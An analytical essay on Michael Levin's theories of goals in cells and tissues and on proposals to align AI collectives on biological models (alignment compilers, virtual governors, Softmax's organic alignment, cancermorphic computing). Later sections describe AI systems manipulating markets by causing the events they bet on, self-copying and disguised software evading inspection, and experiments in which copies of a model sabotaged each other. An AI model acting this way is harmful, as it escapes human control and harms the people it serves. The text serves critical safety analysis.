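Levin also argues that because minds evolved gradually, no generation had real preferences while its parents had none. Engineers can also combine living tissue and machinery in any proportion, which makes a sharp boundary between systems with and without goals even less plausible. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, reply that birds evolved gradually from wingless dinosaurs, yet it isn't useful to say that those dinosaurs could fly to a lesser degree. They are right that a trait that evolved gradually need not have been present at every stage. But their example doesn't establish where goals begin, and the boundary may well be fuzzy.

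### Four test cases

| System | Set-point | Predictive | Functional | Represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | Rolls back to the bottom | Adds nothing to the physics | None | None |
| Thermostat | Restores the temperature on the dial | Adds little, because the mechanism is so simple | Its designer's | The dial stands for a temperature that doesn't matter to the thermostat |
| Lizard automaton | Regrows the picture | Predicts repair of familiar damage | Its trainer's | The weights encode a picture that doesn't matter to the automaton |
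| Planarian fragment | Regrows a worm | Predicts the outcome without molecular details | Survival and reproduction | Disputed |

Levin requires a system with a goal to have a stored set point as well as a tendency to return to a state. Without the set point requirement, a ball in a bowl would have a goal. An experimenter can check for a stored set point by trying to change it without changing the mechanism that acts on it. Turning a thermostat's dial changes the target temperature and leaves the sensor and switch alone, but the only way to change where the ball settles is to reshape or tilt the bowl, whose slope also makes the ball move.

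The original lizard automaton is closer to the ball in the bowl, because the same weights encode the picture and carry out the repair. Later automata that receive an instruction about which picture to grow do have something like a target that can be set separately. Whether planarians have one depends on the unresolved dispute about whether voltage stores the target. If two-headed worms persist only because the tissue at both ends has become head tissue, octanol has changed the tissue itself rather than a stored target.

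### Intelligence as search efficiency

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, try to replace arguments about words with a measurement. They describe a task as a problem space, which consists of the possible states, the available moves, the moves that physics forbids, a way to score each state, and how far ahead the system looks. They then compare the system with a random search of the same space:

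K = log₁₀(expected cost of random search / expected cost for the system)

Efficiency can be measured in time or energy. A system with K = 0 does no better than chance, and one with K = 2 is 100 times more efficient than chance.

Their first case is an amoeba of the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, which follows a chemical gradient for 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length. Without a gradient, the cell wanders at random and spreads out at 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute. The time it would need to cover 100 micrometres this way is roughly the distance squared divided by the rate, or 100² / 35 ≈ 286 minutes, about 17,000 seconds. With the gradient, they put the time at 100 seconds, so K is about 2.2.

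That may be too generous. Chis-Ciure and Levin also say that the cell extends a pseudopod, the bulge it crawls with, of about 3 micrometres every 15 seconds. Even if each pseudopod moved the cell forward by the full 3 micrometres, the journey would take 500 seconds, and K would be about 1.5.

A bigger problem is that the ball in the bowl also scores well. Suppose it starts 100 steps from the bottom and rolls there in 100 steps. A random walk that cannot leave the bowl takes 100² = 10,000 steps on average, so K = 2. In a bowl ten times as wide, K rises to 3, which also casts doubt on the claim that K automatically corrects for the difficulty of the task.

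Chis-Ciure and Levin could answer that the random search must obey the same physical constraints as the system. A ball at rest cannot start rolling uphill, so the random search must also go down, and K falls to 0. But an amoeba's chemistry makes it more likely to move up the gradient, and if a modeller counts that chemistry as a constraint, the amoeba's K falls toward 0 too. The modeller therefore has to decide, before using the formula, what belongs to the cell's strategy and what is just physics.

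Their second case is more impressive. Barium chloride blocks potassium channels, and at one millimole per litre it destroyed the heads of about 83% of planarians within 72 hours. Worms that stayed in the solution started to regrow their heads after about 15 days, and by day 37 they had normal-looking heads that tolerated barium. About 2,700 of the worms' 138,026 known coding sequences had changed in activity. After 30 days in fresh water the worms had lost their tolerance, and barium destroyed their heads again within 24 hours.

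To calculate K, Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm had to find one particular set of ten genes among the 2,700. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ such sets. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new set every 30 hours, they would need about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds to try them all. The worms took 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, which makes K about 21. (The text also calls this a "ten-billion-fold" saving, but K = 21 means a factor of 10²¹.)

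This number is so large almost entirely because of the assumption that nine correct genes are no better than none. If each useful change helped a little by itself, the stem cells could test all 2,700 genes separately in one 30-hour round and keep whatever helped. That would be about 30 times faster than the worms, giving a K of about −1.5, although the worms' time also included growing a head. Keeping the changes that help makes the search less than completely random, but it requires only feedback.

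Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is only as good as the random search it uses for comparison, but they see an advantage in making that choice explicit. They also hope to add up K across nested levels to find where intelligence arises, which works only if the savings multiply. Suppose two stages run one after the other, and each takes 1,000 seconds by random search but 10 seconds for the system. Each stage has a K of 2, but the total times are 2,000 and 20 seconds, so K for the whole process is also 2, not 4. The measure should be more useful for comparing two strains of worm on the same task than for ranking worms against amoebae.

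### Other tests of agency

Laurent Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2018 to use Bayes' rule to compare two kinds of model, agents that pursue a goal and "devices" that only turn inputs into outputs:

odds of an agent = prior odds × P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten displaced nostrils in tadpoles all return to their normal place. An agent model gives each return a probability of 0.6, while a model in which every nostril moves a fixed distance gives it 0.1. The evidence then favours the agent model by 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, to one. But a model in which cells respond to signals from their neighbours might also give each return a probability of 0.6, and the evidence would then favour neither that model nor the agent model. A high score for agency can therefore just mean that nobody has thought of the right mechanism yet.

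Zachary Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2022 that an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A simple thermostat fails this test. If someone rewires it so that switching on cools the room, it will stay on as the room gets colder. The lizard automaton fails too, because its weights stay the same whatever happens to the picture. Planarians in barium come closer to passing, since their usual way of maintaining a head stopped working and they found another. But they may have used a response their ancestors evolved to similar stresses. Giving worms an artificial ion channel whose effects none of their ancestors encountered would be a harder test.

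Watson (2023) looks for delayed gratification, in which a system accepts a short-term loss for a long-term gain. The ability belongs to the system only if its parts acquired it through experience, without a reward for the system as a whole. A ball rolling downhill doesn't qualify because it never takes a short-term loss, and neither does the lizard automaton, which learned from a score for the whole picture.

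Levin and his colleagues claim to have found delayed gratification in bubble sort, a simple program that orders a list by swapping neighbouring numbers. *Разум существует за пределами материи* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article, reports that when they prevented some numbers from moving, the list became less ordered for a while and then improved, although nobody had programmed this strategy.

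However, such a dip can occur without any obstacle. In the list 3, 4, 1, 2, two of the three neighbouring pairs are in the right order. Swapping 4 and 1 is a necessary step toward 1, 2, 3, 4, but it gives 3, 1, 4, 2, in which only one neighbouring pair is in the right order. If we instead count all pairs in the wrong order, neighbouring or not, the count falls from four to three and keeps falling with each swap. So whether the program seems to sacrifice anything depends on how the observer measures order.

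### Does mechanism leave anything for goals to explain?

DiFrisco and Gawne think that goals explain nothing once biologists understand the mechanism and its evolution. Biologists can test what the chemical signals in a healing wound do by altering them, but they cannot test whether the "goal" of healing makes a difference, because they cannot remove it while leaving everything else in place. A whole can also influence its parts without being an agent. A neuron's voltage, for example, depends on its ion channels and also opens and closes them, but calling the voltage an agent adds nothing to the explanation.

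DiFrisco and Gawne also ask how anyone could identify a goal except by looking at the outcome. If a stem cell dies instead of specialising, judging by the outcome would make death its goal. Reliably reaching an outcome from many starting points and despite disturbances doesn't make it a goal either, since animals reliably die and no biologist would call death their goal. Natural selection provides a better standard. Some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently because they mistake the bonnets for water. We can call this a mistake because selection favoured ancestors that laid their eggs in water.

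The charge of circularity is weaker if researchers specify the target in advance. They know where a normal tadpole's nostrils are, so they can predict where displaced ones will go, and the prediction can fail. The jaws of tadpoles treated with ivermectin, for example, became more cramped instead of recovering. But DiFrisco and Gawne are right that a successful prediction does not make the goal an extra cause. A thermostat's set point also acts only through the dial and the switch.

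Their standard creates a problem for the theory that cancer cells revert to ancestral goals. Feeding and dividing may be ancient functions, but selection within a tumour can create new ones. For example, when Tasmanian devil cancers lost molecules that the immune system recognises, they were adapting to life in devils, which no single-celled ancestor had to do.

In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that DiFrisco and Gawne criticize too broad a range of views. He agrees that anyone who claims mechanism and natural selection can't explain agency needs very strong evidence. Levin's electrical theory is not a claim of this kind, because ion channels and gap junctions are mechanisms that selection could have shaped.

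### Goals that keep a system alive

Philosophers such as Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio think a goal requires a particular kind of organisation. In their theory of biological autonomy, a system is an agent if its own organisation makes its behaviour possible and that behaviour helps maintain the organisation. A bacterium qualifies because the sugar it swims toward helps it rebuild itself, including the parts it swims with. A thermostat does not qualify, because keeping a room at 20 °C does not repair the thermostat.

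A planarian fragment also qualifies, since it builds the pharynx it will feed with. A salamander's stump is a harder case because the animal keeps the stump alive. On this account, the goal of regrowing a hand seems to belong to the salamander rather than to the tissue. A cell that kills itself after DNA damage is hardly maintaining its own organisation, but it may be helping to maintain the body's. Cells and organisms therefore count as agents under this theory, but the case for the tissues and organs in between is much weaker.

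Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), who proposed the tissue organisation theory of cancer, are stricter still. In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, they write that only cells can express minimal agency, though they also describe whole organisms as agents. In their view, an agent must act on its surroundings to its own benefit, anticipate outcomes when it chooses, and be able to fail. It must also have a history, because organisms come from earlier organisms, whereas a flame can appear spontaneously. They conclude that a machine's apparent goals are those of the people who made it, and that an AI system is unlikely to acquire goals of its own because it cannot maintain itself or produce its own hardware. Jaeger (2023) likewise regards algorithms as automated tools rather than proper agents.

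This is a good reason to distinguish the origin of a goal from its pursuit. A goal's origin does not limit how effectively a machine can pursue it. A guided missile has only its makers' goals, but it can still track and hit a target.

In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Levin responds that describing a living thing as a machine suits some purposes, such as orthopaedic surgery, but not others, such as psychotherapy. This is sensible advice about methods, but it does not answer Mossio, because whether a system's activity keeps it in existence does not depend on the observer.

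Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, argues that goals come from outside the system: a goal-directed thing moves within a larger field that keeps steering it back on course, as a sugar gradient steers a bacterium. In a planarian fragment, gradients of Wnt or voltage surround each cell and could guide it. Nothing comparable surrounds a fragment in a dish of plain water. McShea's account would therefore make the cells goal-directed but not the fragment, which would be the source of their guidance.

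### Representation and the meaning of "cognition"

Critics also worry that "cognition" will become meaningless if it applies to every cell. Chis-Ciure and Levin respond to three such critics. The philosopher Fred Adams says that real cognition needs internal states that represent something in a particular way and can be wrong. The philosopher Carrie Figdor objects to transferring mental terms between species without considering how each trait evolved. Loy and colleagues reviewed experiments on learning in single-celled organisms and found that some results do not replicate reliably.

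Chis-Ciure and Levin argue against Adams by citing planarians that have one head but an altered voltage pattern. They say this pattern represents a future two-headed body, because the worm will build one if someone cuts it. Such a state would be a representation in a useful sense, because it would stand for something that does not yet exist. But nobody has shown that the voltage pattern predicts which of these worms will grow a second head.

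It is also unclear how the pattern could be wrong. If the pattern sets the target, a worm whose pattern specifies two heads has succeeded when it grows them. We can call the pattern itself a mistake only by another standard, such as the body shape that natural selection favoured. So even this candidate for a represented goal depends on a functional goal.

Their general reply is that whether something has cognition depends on the observer, who should keep whichever description leads to the most discoveries. That is a reasonable policy for a laboratory, but it supports only predictive goals. If a tissue's goals depend on what an observer finds useful, the usefulness of describing it that way cannot show that anything matters to the tissue.

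### Levin's "Platonic space"

Levin has since gone much further. Levin (2025), in *Platonic space*, presented some speculative thoughts, still "very much in flux", about patterns that underlie life and mind. By the following March, Levin (2026), in *A short argument on Platonic Space*, considered the ideas ready to drive new research. Levin (2026), in *Ingressing Minds*, published that September, sets out the hypothesis in full. The argument runs roughly as follows:

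1. Mathematical truths do not depend on the physical world. The properties of a circle would be the same if every round object disappeared.
2. These truths affect what happens in the physical world.
3. Xenobots and anthrobots have shapes and abilities for which they have no history of selection.
4. Their shapes and abilities therefore come partly from a non-physical space of patterns. Mathematical truths are the passive patterns in this space, and some of the more active ones are minds.

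The name refers to Plato, who held that ideal forms exist independently of matter. *Ingressing Minds* claims that the patterns enter machines as well as organisms, and that a mind relates to its body as a mathematical truth relates to physics. In *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, Levin adds that we are such patterns ourselves.

Step 2 relies on an account of causes by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which A causes B if changing A would have changed B. But a mathematical truth can explain an event even though no one can change that truth to test its effect. For example, some cicadas emerge every 13 or 17 years, possibly because predators with shorter cycles find it hard to match a cycle that lasts a prime number of years. If so, the fact that 13 is prime helps to explain the cicadas' cycle, but a biologist could only change the length of the cycle, not whether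 13 is prime.

The step from 3 to 4 is weaker, because a body that is new to evolution can still consist of cells doing familiar things. Antipov reports a related objection from the physicist Sara Walker, who has worked with Levin. She suggests that unusual conditions could reactivate ancient genes, and that new combinations of active genes could give cells new properties. Simple programs can also produce surprising results by repeating the same operations under changing conditions. Even if abstract patterns do shape living things, that would not show that any of them are minds.

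According to Quanta Magazine's *Does Behavior Emerge From Beyond the Physical World?* (2026), Levin wrote on X that the hypothesis had drawn more pushback than any of his other unpopular positions, and he apologised to colleagues for "any shrapnel". The hypothesis also weakens Ball's defence of biological agency, because Levin now says that physical explanations are insufficient.

Levin wrote in 2022 that researchers could investigate his electrical hypotheses without accepting that minds are everywhere, and the same reasoning applies to Platonic space. In the planarian experiments, researchers varied drugs, voltages and cuts, then counted the worms' heads. Nobody measured or altered a non-physical pattern, and the counts would be the same if no such pattern existed. Such experiments could support the Platonic hypothesis only if it predicted a result that a physical account does not.

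### The kind of goal the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest for set-point goals. Cells regulate their own chemistry, and planarian fragments and many deformed tadpole faces reach a normal shape from unusual starting points. But for tissues, nobody has yet cleanly separated a stored target from the machinery that does the repair. Natural selection also gives cells and whole animals functional goals. Attributing aims to a tissue can predict what it will build, but this is no reason to prefer a goal to a mechanism that predicts the same thing. Planarians may represent the body they will build, if voltage does store the target. No experiment so far gives a reason to think the outcome matters to the tissue.

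## Proposals for building AI collectives on the model of cells

An engineer can copy how cells coordinate without settling whether a tissue's goals matter to it. Since 2025 researchers have proposed several ways to do this with AI. Some proposals would connect agents through shared signals such as prices, and others would give the parts of a machine more freedom. Softmax, a San Francisco company, trains agents in groups so that they learn to share goals. Most of these ideas have not been built. They are also less independent than their number suggests, because Levin co-wrote at least three of them and collaborates with Softmax, and Lyons and colleagues thank both Bennett and Softmax's Emmett Shear for comments on a draft.

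### Misalignment as an externality

Economists speak of an externality when one party's actions affect another and no price or agreement accounts for the effect. Lyons and colleagues think of misalignment in the same way, as AI doing things to people that those people did not choose. They argue that economists have never managed to define an externality, and use an example of two neighbours to show why.

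Alice throws loud parties that keep Bob awake. Suppose the parties are worth $10 to her and sleep is worth $20 to him. If both are rational, Bob can pay her $15 to stop, which leaves each of them $5 better off and removes the externality. Now suppose the parties are worth $20 and sleep is worth $10. Bob cannot offer enough to change her mind, so he puts up with the noise. An economist who assumes that Bob is rational must say that he chose the noise as the best of his options, so this is not an externality either. The same reasoning would imply that Bob chooses things he has no power to change, such as the orbit of Mars.

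Lyons and colleagues solve this by limiting what an agent can choose. They define an externality as an event that matters to an agent's goals but lies outside its cognitive light cone, so the agent cannot regulate it. Carbon monoxide is an externality for a household without a detector, but a storm may not be, because people can insure against it.

Economists can often manage without this definition. Suppose the parties are worth $10 and sleep is worth $20, but negotiating a deal would cost $12. The deal would create only $10 of benefit, so the neighbours don't make it and the noise continues. A rule against late parties that cost nothing to enforce would leave them $10 better off in total. Lyons and colleagues reply that the cost of bargaining is a cost like any other, so Bob is still choosing the noise. They may be right about the word "choose", but the neighbours are still $10 worse off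 in total than they would be under the rule.

The definition also allows outcomes that people would object to. If Bob decides that quiet is too expensive, he lies awake every night, but the noise doesn't count as an externality. If Alice learns that Bob will pay for quiet, she can threaten to throw parties she doesn't enjoy. An AI system could likewise demand payment for not causing harm.

Lyons and colleagues regard misalignment as reciprocal, an idea they take from the economist Ronald Coase. If Alice's parties bother her neighbour, stopping them would harm Alice, so either of the two could count as the cause of the problem. Lyons and colleagues would attribute misalignment between humans and AI to whichever side can fix it more easily. This makes sense for neighbours with equal standing, but applying it to AI assumes that an AI system's goals should count alongside those of people.

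### Prices and the alignment compiler

In this theory, prices play the same role in an economy as electrical signals do in a body. When someone's loaf goes mouldy, they buy another, which raises the price of bread slightly. Other shoppers then buy a little less, without knowing whose loaf went mouldy, much as a cell responds to a stress signal from an unknown neighbour. Prices can also influence physical shape, as when a tax on windows led people to build houses with few of them. Externalities correspond to cancer, because in both, signals fail to connect an agent to the effects of its actions.

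Sending a price signal costs money, whereas a cell can easily raise a false alarm by leaking stress molecules. This cost discourages false alarms, but it also means that a hungry person with no money has no effect on the price of bread, while a rich AI system could have more influence than most people.

Lyons and colleagues write that alignment has nothing to do with how well the agents' values match, but in their conclusion they say it comes from giving humans and AI a common goal. These are different proposals, because bakers and shoppers coordinate through prices without sharing a goal. There is some support for the broader claim that alignment is a property of the whole system, since Shen and colleagues found more misalignment in teams of aligned models than in single models. But that finding is not evidence that prices work better than other ways of connecting agents.

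The proposed "alignment compiler" takes its name from the anatomical compiler, a hypothetical technology that would translate a desired body shape into the signals that lead cells to build it. A market version draws on a proposal for central banks. Suppose a bank wants total spending in the economy to grow by 5% a year. It creates a contract that becomes more valuable if growth exceeds the target. Each purchase of the contract automatically triggers a step that lowers expected growth, and each bet against it triggers a step that raises expected growth. Trading settles when traders expect 5% growth, and the bank never needs a detailed model of the economy.

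An alignment compiler would apply this to the behaviour of AI systems. The systems would trade contracts on outcomes that people want, and the trades would trigger changes in what people do. The purpose is to get the systems to reveal honestly what humans would need to do for the systems to align with them. Lyons and colleagues present the compiler as a general concept and have not built one or specified the terms of a contract.

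Writing the contract would be difficult, because nobody publishes a measure of aligned behaviour comparable to governments' figures for total spending. Ensuring honest trading is a bigger problem. Market prices reflect what traders believe when traders can profit only by being right, but an AI system may be able to cause the event it bets on. Suppose a contract costs 5 cents and pays $1 if an AI system causes a serious accident this year. A system that buys 1,000 contracts for $50 and then causes the accident collects $1,000. Contracts on the worst outcomes might be worthless, because nobody would be left to pay. Lyons and colleagues mention the risk that AI systems will make plans that people can neither predict nor regulate. Such systems would probably also be good at manipulating the market.

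### Alignment to a virtual governor

*Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* extends the argument from prices to shared signals in general. Its main example is the electricity grid. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the alternating current falls, and each generator responds by producing more power. If generator i adds kᵢ megawatts for every hertz that the frequency falls, an increase in demand of D lowers the frequency by

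Δf = D / Σᵢ kᵢ

Suppose demand rises by 100 megawatts on a 50 Hz grid with two generators, one with k = 200 and the other with k = 300. The frequency falls by 0.2 Hz, and the generators add 40 and 60 megawatts. Supply matches demand again, although neither generator receives information about total demand or what the other is doing.

The paper uses "virtual governor" to mean the objective that such a network of signals leads its parts to serve, even though no part contains it. Other examples are prices, the voltage patterns of tissues, and the centre of gravity of a hollow sphere. The last example makes the concept very broad, because a sphere does not correct errors.

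The grid fits the theory imperfectly, because its control is not fully decentralised and some of its parts contain a target. In the example, the frequency stays at 49.8 Hz, but real grids usually return to 50 Hz because a control centre adjusts the generators' settings. Each generator's controller also stores the target frequency.

The paper calls such signals "the only way alignment can occur" in decentralised systems whose parts do not represent the system's goals. It argues that if the parts did not respond to signals about the system's errors, their behaviour could not reliably correct those errors.

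The restriction to parts that do not represent the goal excludes many cases, including the simulated cells that each carry a plan of the whole body and AI agents whose instructions describe the team's task. But the paper drops the restriction in its conclusion and says that alignment in decentralised systems always takes this form.

The claim also seems to have counterexamples within the restriction. For example, people in a line could each keep moving to the midpoint between their two neighbours, while the people at the ends stand still. The line would return to even spacing after any disturbance, even though nobody receives a signal about how uneven the whole line is. If the gaps between neighbours count as such signals, then almost any interaction counts as a virtual governor, and the claim rules out very little.

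Mosaic embryos are another difficulty. Their cells build a body largely by following fates fixed in the egg, without needing to respond to errors in the body's overall shape. Denying that these cells are aligned, on the grounds that they cannot replace a lost part, would make the claim true by definition.

The paper also appeals to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, likening the virtual governor to the dictator in that theorem. The theorem is about rules that combine members' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Arrow proved that if a rule gives a consistent group ranking whatever the members' rankings are, respects unanimous preferences, and compares any two options using only the members' rankings of those two, then one member must be a dictator whose preferences always prevail. But Arrow's dictator is a member of the group, unlike a virtual governor. The theorem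 also covers only rankings, while prices reflect how much people will pay.

For AI, the paper proposes shaping the signals that agents respond to, through tools such as taxes, subsidies and prediction markets. These tools already influence people and companies, but the paper does not test them on AI agents. It says this approach can fail when agents leave a virtual governor, as cells do in cancer, or when several governors compete for the same agents. It interprets cryptic planarians, which sometimes grow a second head, as an example of such competition.

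The paper says virtual governors will solve the alignment problem "in one sense or another", but acknowledges that their objectives may not match those of any human or organisation. The solution therefore concerns only whether the parts serve the whole. Researchers would need to predict a governor's objective from its signals to find out whether the whole serves human interests, and the paper leaves that prediction to future work.

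### Organic alignment at Softmax

Shear, who founded the streaming site Twitch and was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI, started Softmax with Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin. Softmax's *Align to flourish* defines organic alignment as the process by which individuals who depend on each other come to share the goal of their group's flourishing. Liver cells and muscle cells do very different things, but in this view they share the deeper goal of keeping the organism healthy.

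The company contrasts this with hierarchical alignment, in which an AI system obeys a person or a set of rules. A hierarchy works until the person or the rules are wrong, which will happen more often as the AI becomes more capable. Softmax therefore calls hierarchical alignment a trap that works best when AI is weak. In an interview with a16z, a venture capital firm, Shear argued that AI should learn to care about people and be able to refuse harmful requests.

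This is a weakness of obedience, but it does not show that goals learned in a group will be better. Agents could learn to care about the flourishing of a group that does not include humans. Softmax's plan addresses this risk only at its last stage. Agents would first learn to align in small groups, through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) in simple game worlds. If that worked, each group would act as a larger agent, and these larger agents would learn to align with each other. Softmax would repeat the cycle until the agents could join humans in the same kind of relationship.

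Softmax's open-source project, Metta AI, provides code for studying how cooperation emerges, and the company's *CoGames* lets researchers train agents for a set of tests called the Alignment League Benchmark. In the original game, Cogs vs Clips, agents can communicate only by moving and displaying emoji-like symbols. Teammates share a single score, so they have to cooperate to do well.

Because all the agents share a score, none can gain at its teammates' expense, so this tests coordination more than alignment. In other games, cooperation is only a means of winning. Softmax's *Division standings* describes one in which language-model agents negotiate, transfer tokens and elect a consul who taxes everyone, and the agent with the most tokens wins. To test organic alignment, researchers could train agents together, then place them with unfamiliar agents and give them chances to gain by secretly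 exploiting the group. Agents that had adopted the group's goal would pass up those chances.

By late 2026 the company was addressing a wider public. Softmax's *Train, eval, test, repeat* invites people to enter their own coding agents in multiplayer leagues and says the skills the agents learn will carry over to the real world. It describes Softmax as an independent research lab supported by a small group of individuals and organisations. Softmax's *Essays and research* lists an April 2026 piece on teaching AI to "supercooperate" and two October 2026 essays by Bloomin and Shear, one on trust and one surveying alignment research. Neither the mission statement nor the description of the leagues reports that the small-group stage has succeeded.

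### Failures like cancer and failures like coups

Shear compares the failure of hierarchical alignment to a coup, in which someone takes the top position and gains control of everything below it, and the failure of organic alignment to cancer, which begins when one part stops cooperating. Shear argues that once agents share a goal, becoming smarter helps them stay aligned. The disadvantage is that every agent must keep aligning itself and could make a mistake at any step.

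A critic replied in an online discussion that this stability depends on attackers not having too great an advantage over defenders. Shear answered that a body needs both cells that generally try to stay aligned and an immune system for when they don't. He added that endless growth is a form of cancer, so an AI trying to take control of everything has already become cancerous. The critic still objected that an immune system would only give a false sense of security if attackers had a large enough advantage.

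Shear's answer brings organic alignment much closer to the evolutionary account, in which shared genes and enforcement keep cells cooperating. An immune system kills abnormal cells without their agreement, so it is a form of control. It also protects a body of trillions of cells, where the death of any one usually does little harm. In a team of ten AI agents, one defector is a tenth of the team, and it may be as capable as the agents guarding against it. *Align to flourish* does not describe an immune system for AI.

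The same critic thought evolution's example gives organic alignment only a little support. Evolution cannot design an organism from the top down, so the fact that it doesn't use that method does not show that the method is worse. The critic also asked whether agents would adopt cooperative values or cooperate only while it benefited them, and thought the research might mostly make AI more capable. Softmax accepts part of the last point, describing its plan as "capabilities growth that leads with organic alignment the whole way".

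### Giving the parts more autonomy

Pezzulo and Levin are more interested in making machines flexible than in making them safe. They draw five design principles from living things:

1. Organisms maintain themselves and set their own goals from the start.
2. They assemble themselves from parts that are also active.
3. They continually rebuild themselves.
4. They make use of physical limits, such as scarce energy, instead of merely putting up with them.
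5. Signals at every level let the whole set a goal without dictating each part's actions.

AI already has partial counterparts. Some systems choose what they learn from, some improve by playing against themselves, and some robots can assemble themselves from modules. But people still make the modules, and they usually choose a system's architecture and its loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. Pezzulo and Levin list both kinds of reliance on people as gaps to fill.

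Pezzulo and Levin acknowledge that if a system's software and hardware both keep changing, people may not know how to evaluate or control it reliably. They propose that a system should be able to revise its goals only within protected limits, but they do not explain how to protect those limits from a system that rebuilds itself. They also say that "robot cancer" is not yet a problem because the parts of current machines have so little autonomy, but following their principles would make it possible.

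*Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence* goes further and takes designs from tumours. Metastasis, the spread of cancer to new organs, suggests a sensor network whose surviving nodes form temporary networks when the central server fails. The growth of blood vessels into tumours suggests programs that take computing power from neighbouring machines when their own runs short. Immune evasion suggests defensive software that disguises itself as harmless, and mutation suggests programs that randomly alter themselves and keep the changes that help.

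The paper is conceptual, and its best examples of working technology do not depend on the comparison with cancer. Self-healing networks already reroute messages around failed nodes, and security teams use decoy servers to divert attackers. According to the paper, cancer differs from evolutionary algorithms because its mutations respond immediately to the situation instead of spreading over generations. But tumours also evolve over generations, as cells with useful mutations leave more descendants, a process that programmers have long copied.

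Fewer than 0.01% of circulating tumour cells colonise another organ, so a network that copied metastasis closely could waste most of its resources on copies that fail. Its programs could also drain resources from the machines around them, mutate until they became unstable, or use their disguises to attack. The paper suggests mathematical limits that keep the system stable and checkpoints that erase harmful mutations, but tumours come from cells that got past such checkpoints. AI agents that copied themselves, took resources from others and hid from inspection would be very hard for people to control.

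Bennett's advice to use the weakest constraints that still produce the desired behaviour is much more modest. In a team of AI agents, the lead could specify which tests a program must pass and let the subagents decide how to write it. But engineers cannot determine from the theory when a given team's constraints are too tight or too loose, so they would need to run experiments to find out.

### Evidence for the proposed counterparts

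| Biological mechanism | Proposed AI counterpart | Evidence that the counterpart works |
|---|---|---|
| Cells share stress signals | Prices and an alignment compiler | Prices coordinate people, but nobody has built an alignment compiler |
| A voltage pattern guides cells toward a body shape | Shared signals that act as a virtual governor | Grids balance supply and demand this way, with some central control; the proposal has no test on AI agents |
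| Specialised cells serve one organism | Agents that learn organic alignment in groups | Softmax has built games and leagues, but its descriptions of them report no success at the small-group stage |
| The immune system removes abnormal cells | Defences against agents that stop cooperating | Shear considers them necessary, but Softmax's mission statement includes no design |
| Active cells assemble and rebuild a body | Machines that build themselves and revise their own goals | Modular robots can assemble themselves, but from parts that people make |
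| Tumours spread to new organs | Tasks that move to surviving machines | Self-healing networks do something similar without imitating cancer |
| Tumours hide from the immune system | Defensive software that disguises itself | Decoy servers can divert attackers; software that hides as tumours do is only a proposal |
| Cells adapt locally | Subagents that choose their own methods | Bennett's argument is theoretical and does not identify the right amount of freedom |

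## Testing the analogy against real AI collectives

Teams of language-model agents already do real work, though nobody designed them to imitate tissue. Experiments on these teams can help to show whether the lessons from cells apply to AI. The argument for applying them has four premises:

1. Certain mechanisms keep the cells of a body cooperating.
2. AI collectives have these mechanisms, or engineers could add them.
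3. In an AI collective, the mechanisms would keep the parts serving the whole.
4. A whole whose parts serve it is good for people.

The first premise is well supported for shared genes, limits on cell division and the removal of damaged cells. The evidence is weaker for electrical coupling, since blocking gap junctions in tadpoles led to slightly fewer tumours, not more. An engineer who wants to copy whatever prevents cancer should therefore start with common interests and enforcement.

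### Copies of one model are not quite clones

The agents in a team are often copies of one model, with identical weights. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this similarity may reduce misalignment within the collective. But Hamilton's rule depends on shared genes for helping, not on similarity in general. Over many generations, selection for such genes produced cells that act in the interest of their clone. No comparable process has trained language models to help other agents running on the same weights. An agent's goal in a task also comes largely from its instructions.

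Anthropic ran an experiment that shows the difference. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Anthropic tested several models, each in 120 four-hour runs. Copies of every model soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage each other's work. Copies of Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, but most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

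Liver cells and muscle cells have different tasks too, but the body reproduces only if both succeed. Clones cooperate because of this common interest, and AI agents can get such an interest only from their tasks or training.

Identical weights also make agents fail in the same way at the same time. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started together gave their branch of a software project the same name. When agents had to share limited computing capacity and had no other way to coordinate, one group sent 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. If three reviewers each miss a certain flaw 5% of the time, all three miss it in 1 of 8,000 cases when their mistakes are independent, but in 1 of 20 when they have the same blind spot.

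Cells in a clone also share weaknesses, but a cancer usually begins with a mutation that most of the body's cells lack. A flaw in a model's weights is present in every copy, just as a cheating mutation in an egg is present in every cell that grows from it. Natural selection removes such mutations, but people would have to notice flawed AI teams and replace them. Anderson (2026) recommends in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the models monitoring a team differ from the models in it, and ideally come from another family.

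### Text instead of shared chemistry

*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022) describes the anonymous exchange of signals through gap junctions as a kind of "mind meld". AI agents mostly exchange text, which can include the sender's name and which the recipient can doubt or ignore.

Levin argues that coupled cells cannot cheat each other, because whatever a cell does to its neighbour immediately affects the cell itself. He relates this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting, whatever the other does, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In Levin's version, the players can also merge or split.

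Suppose that two cells get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If a fraction s of each cell's payoff leaks to the other, defecting against a cooperator brings 5(1 − s), while mutual cooperation still brings 3, so a cell does better by cooperating once s is above 0.4. Partial coupling can therefore be enough to make cooperation the better choice. A shared score gives AI agents the same incentive without mixing their internal states.

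However, coupling removes a cell's advantage only when the benefit can spread to its neighbours through gap junctions. A mutant cell's descendants do not pass through these junctions, so the cell can still gain by dividing. This may be why the tadpoles' tumour cells could form lumps while connected to the body.

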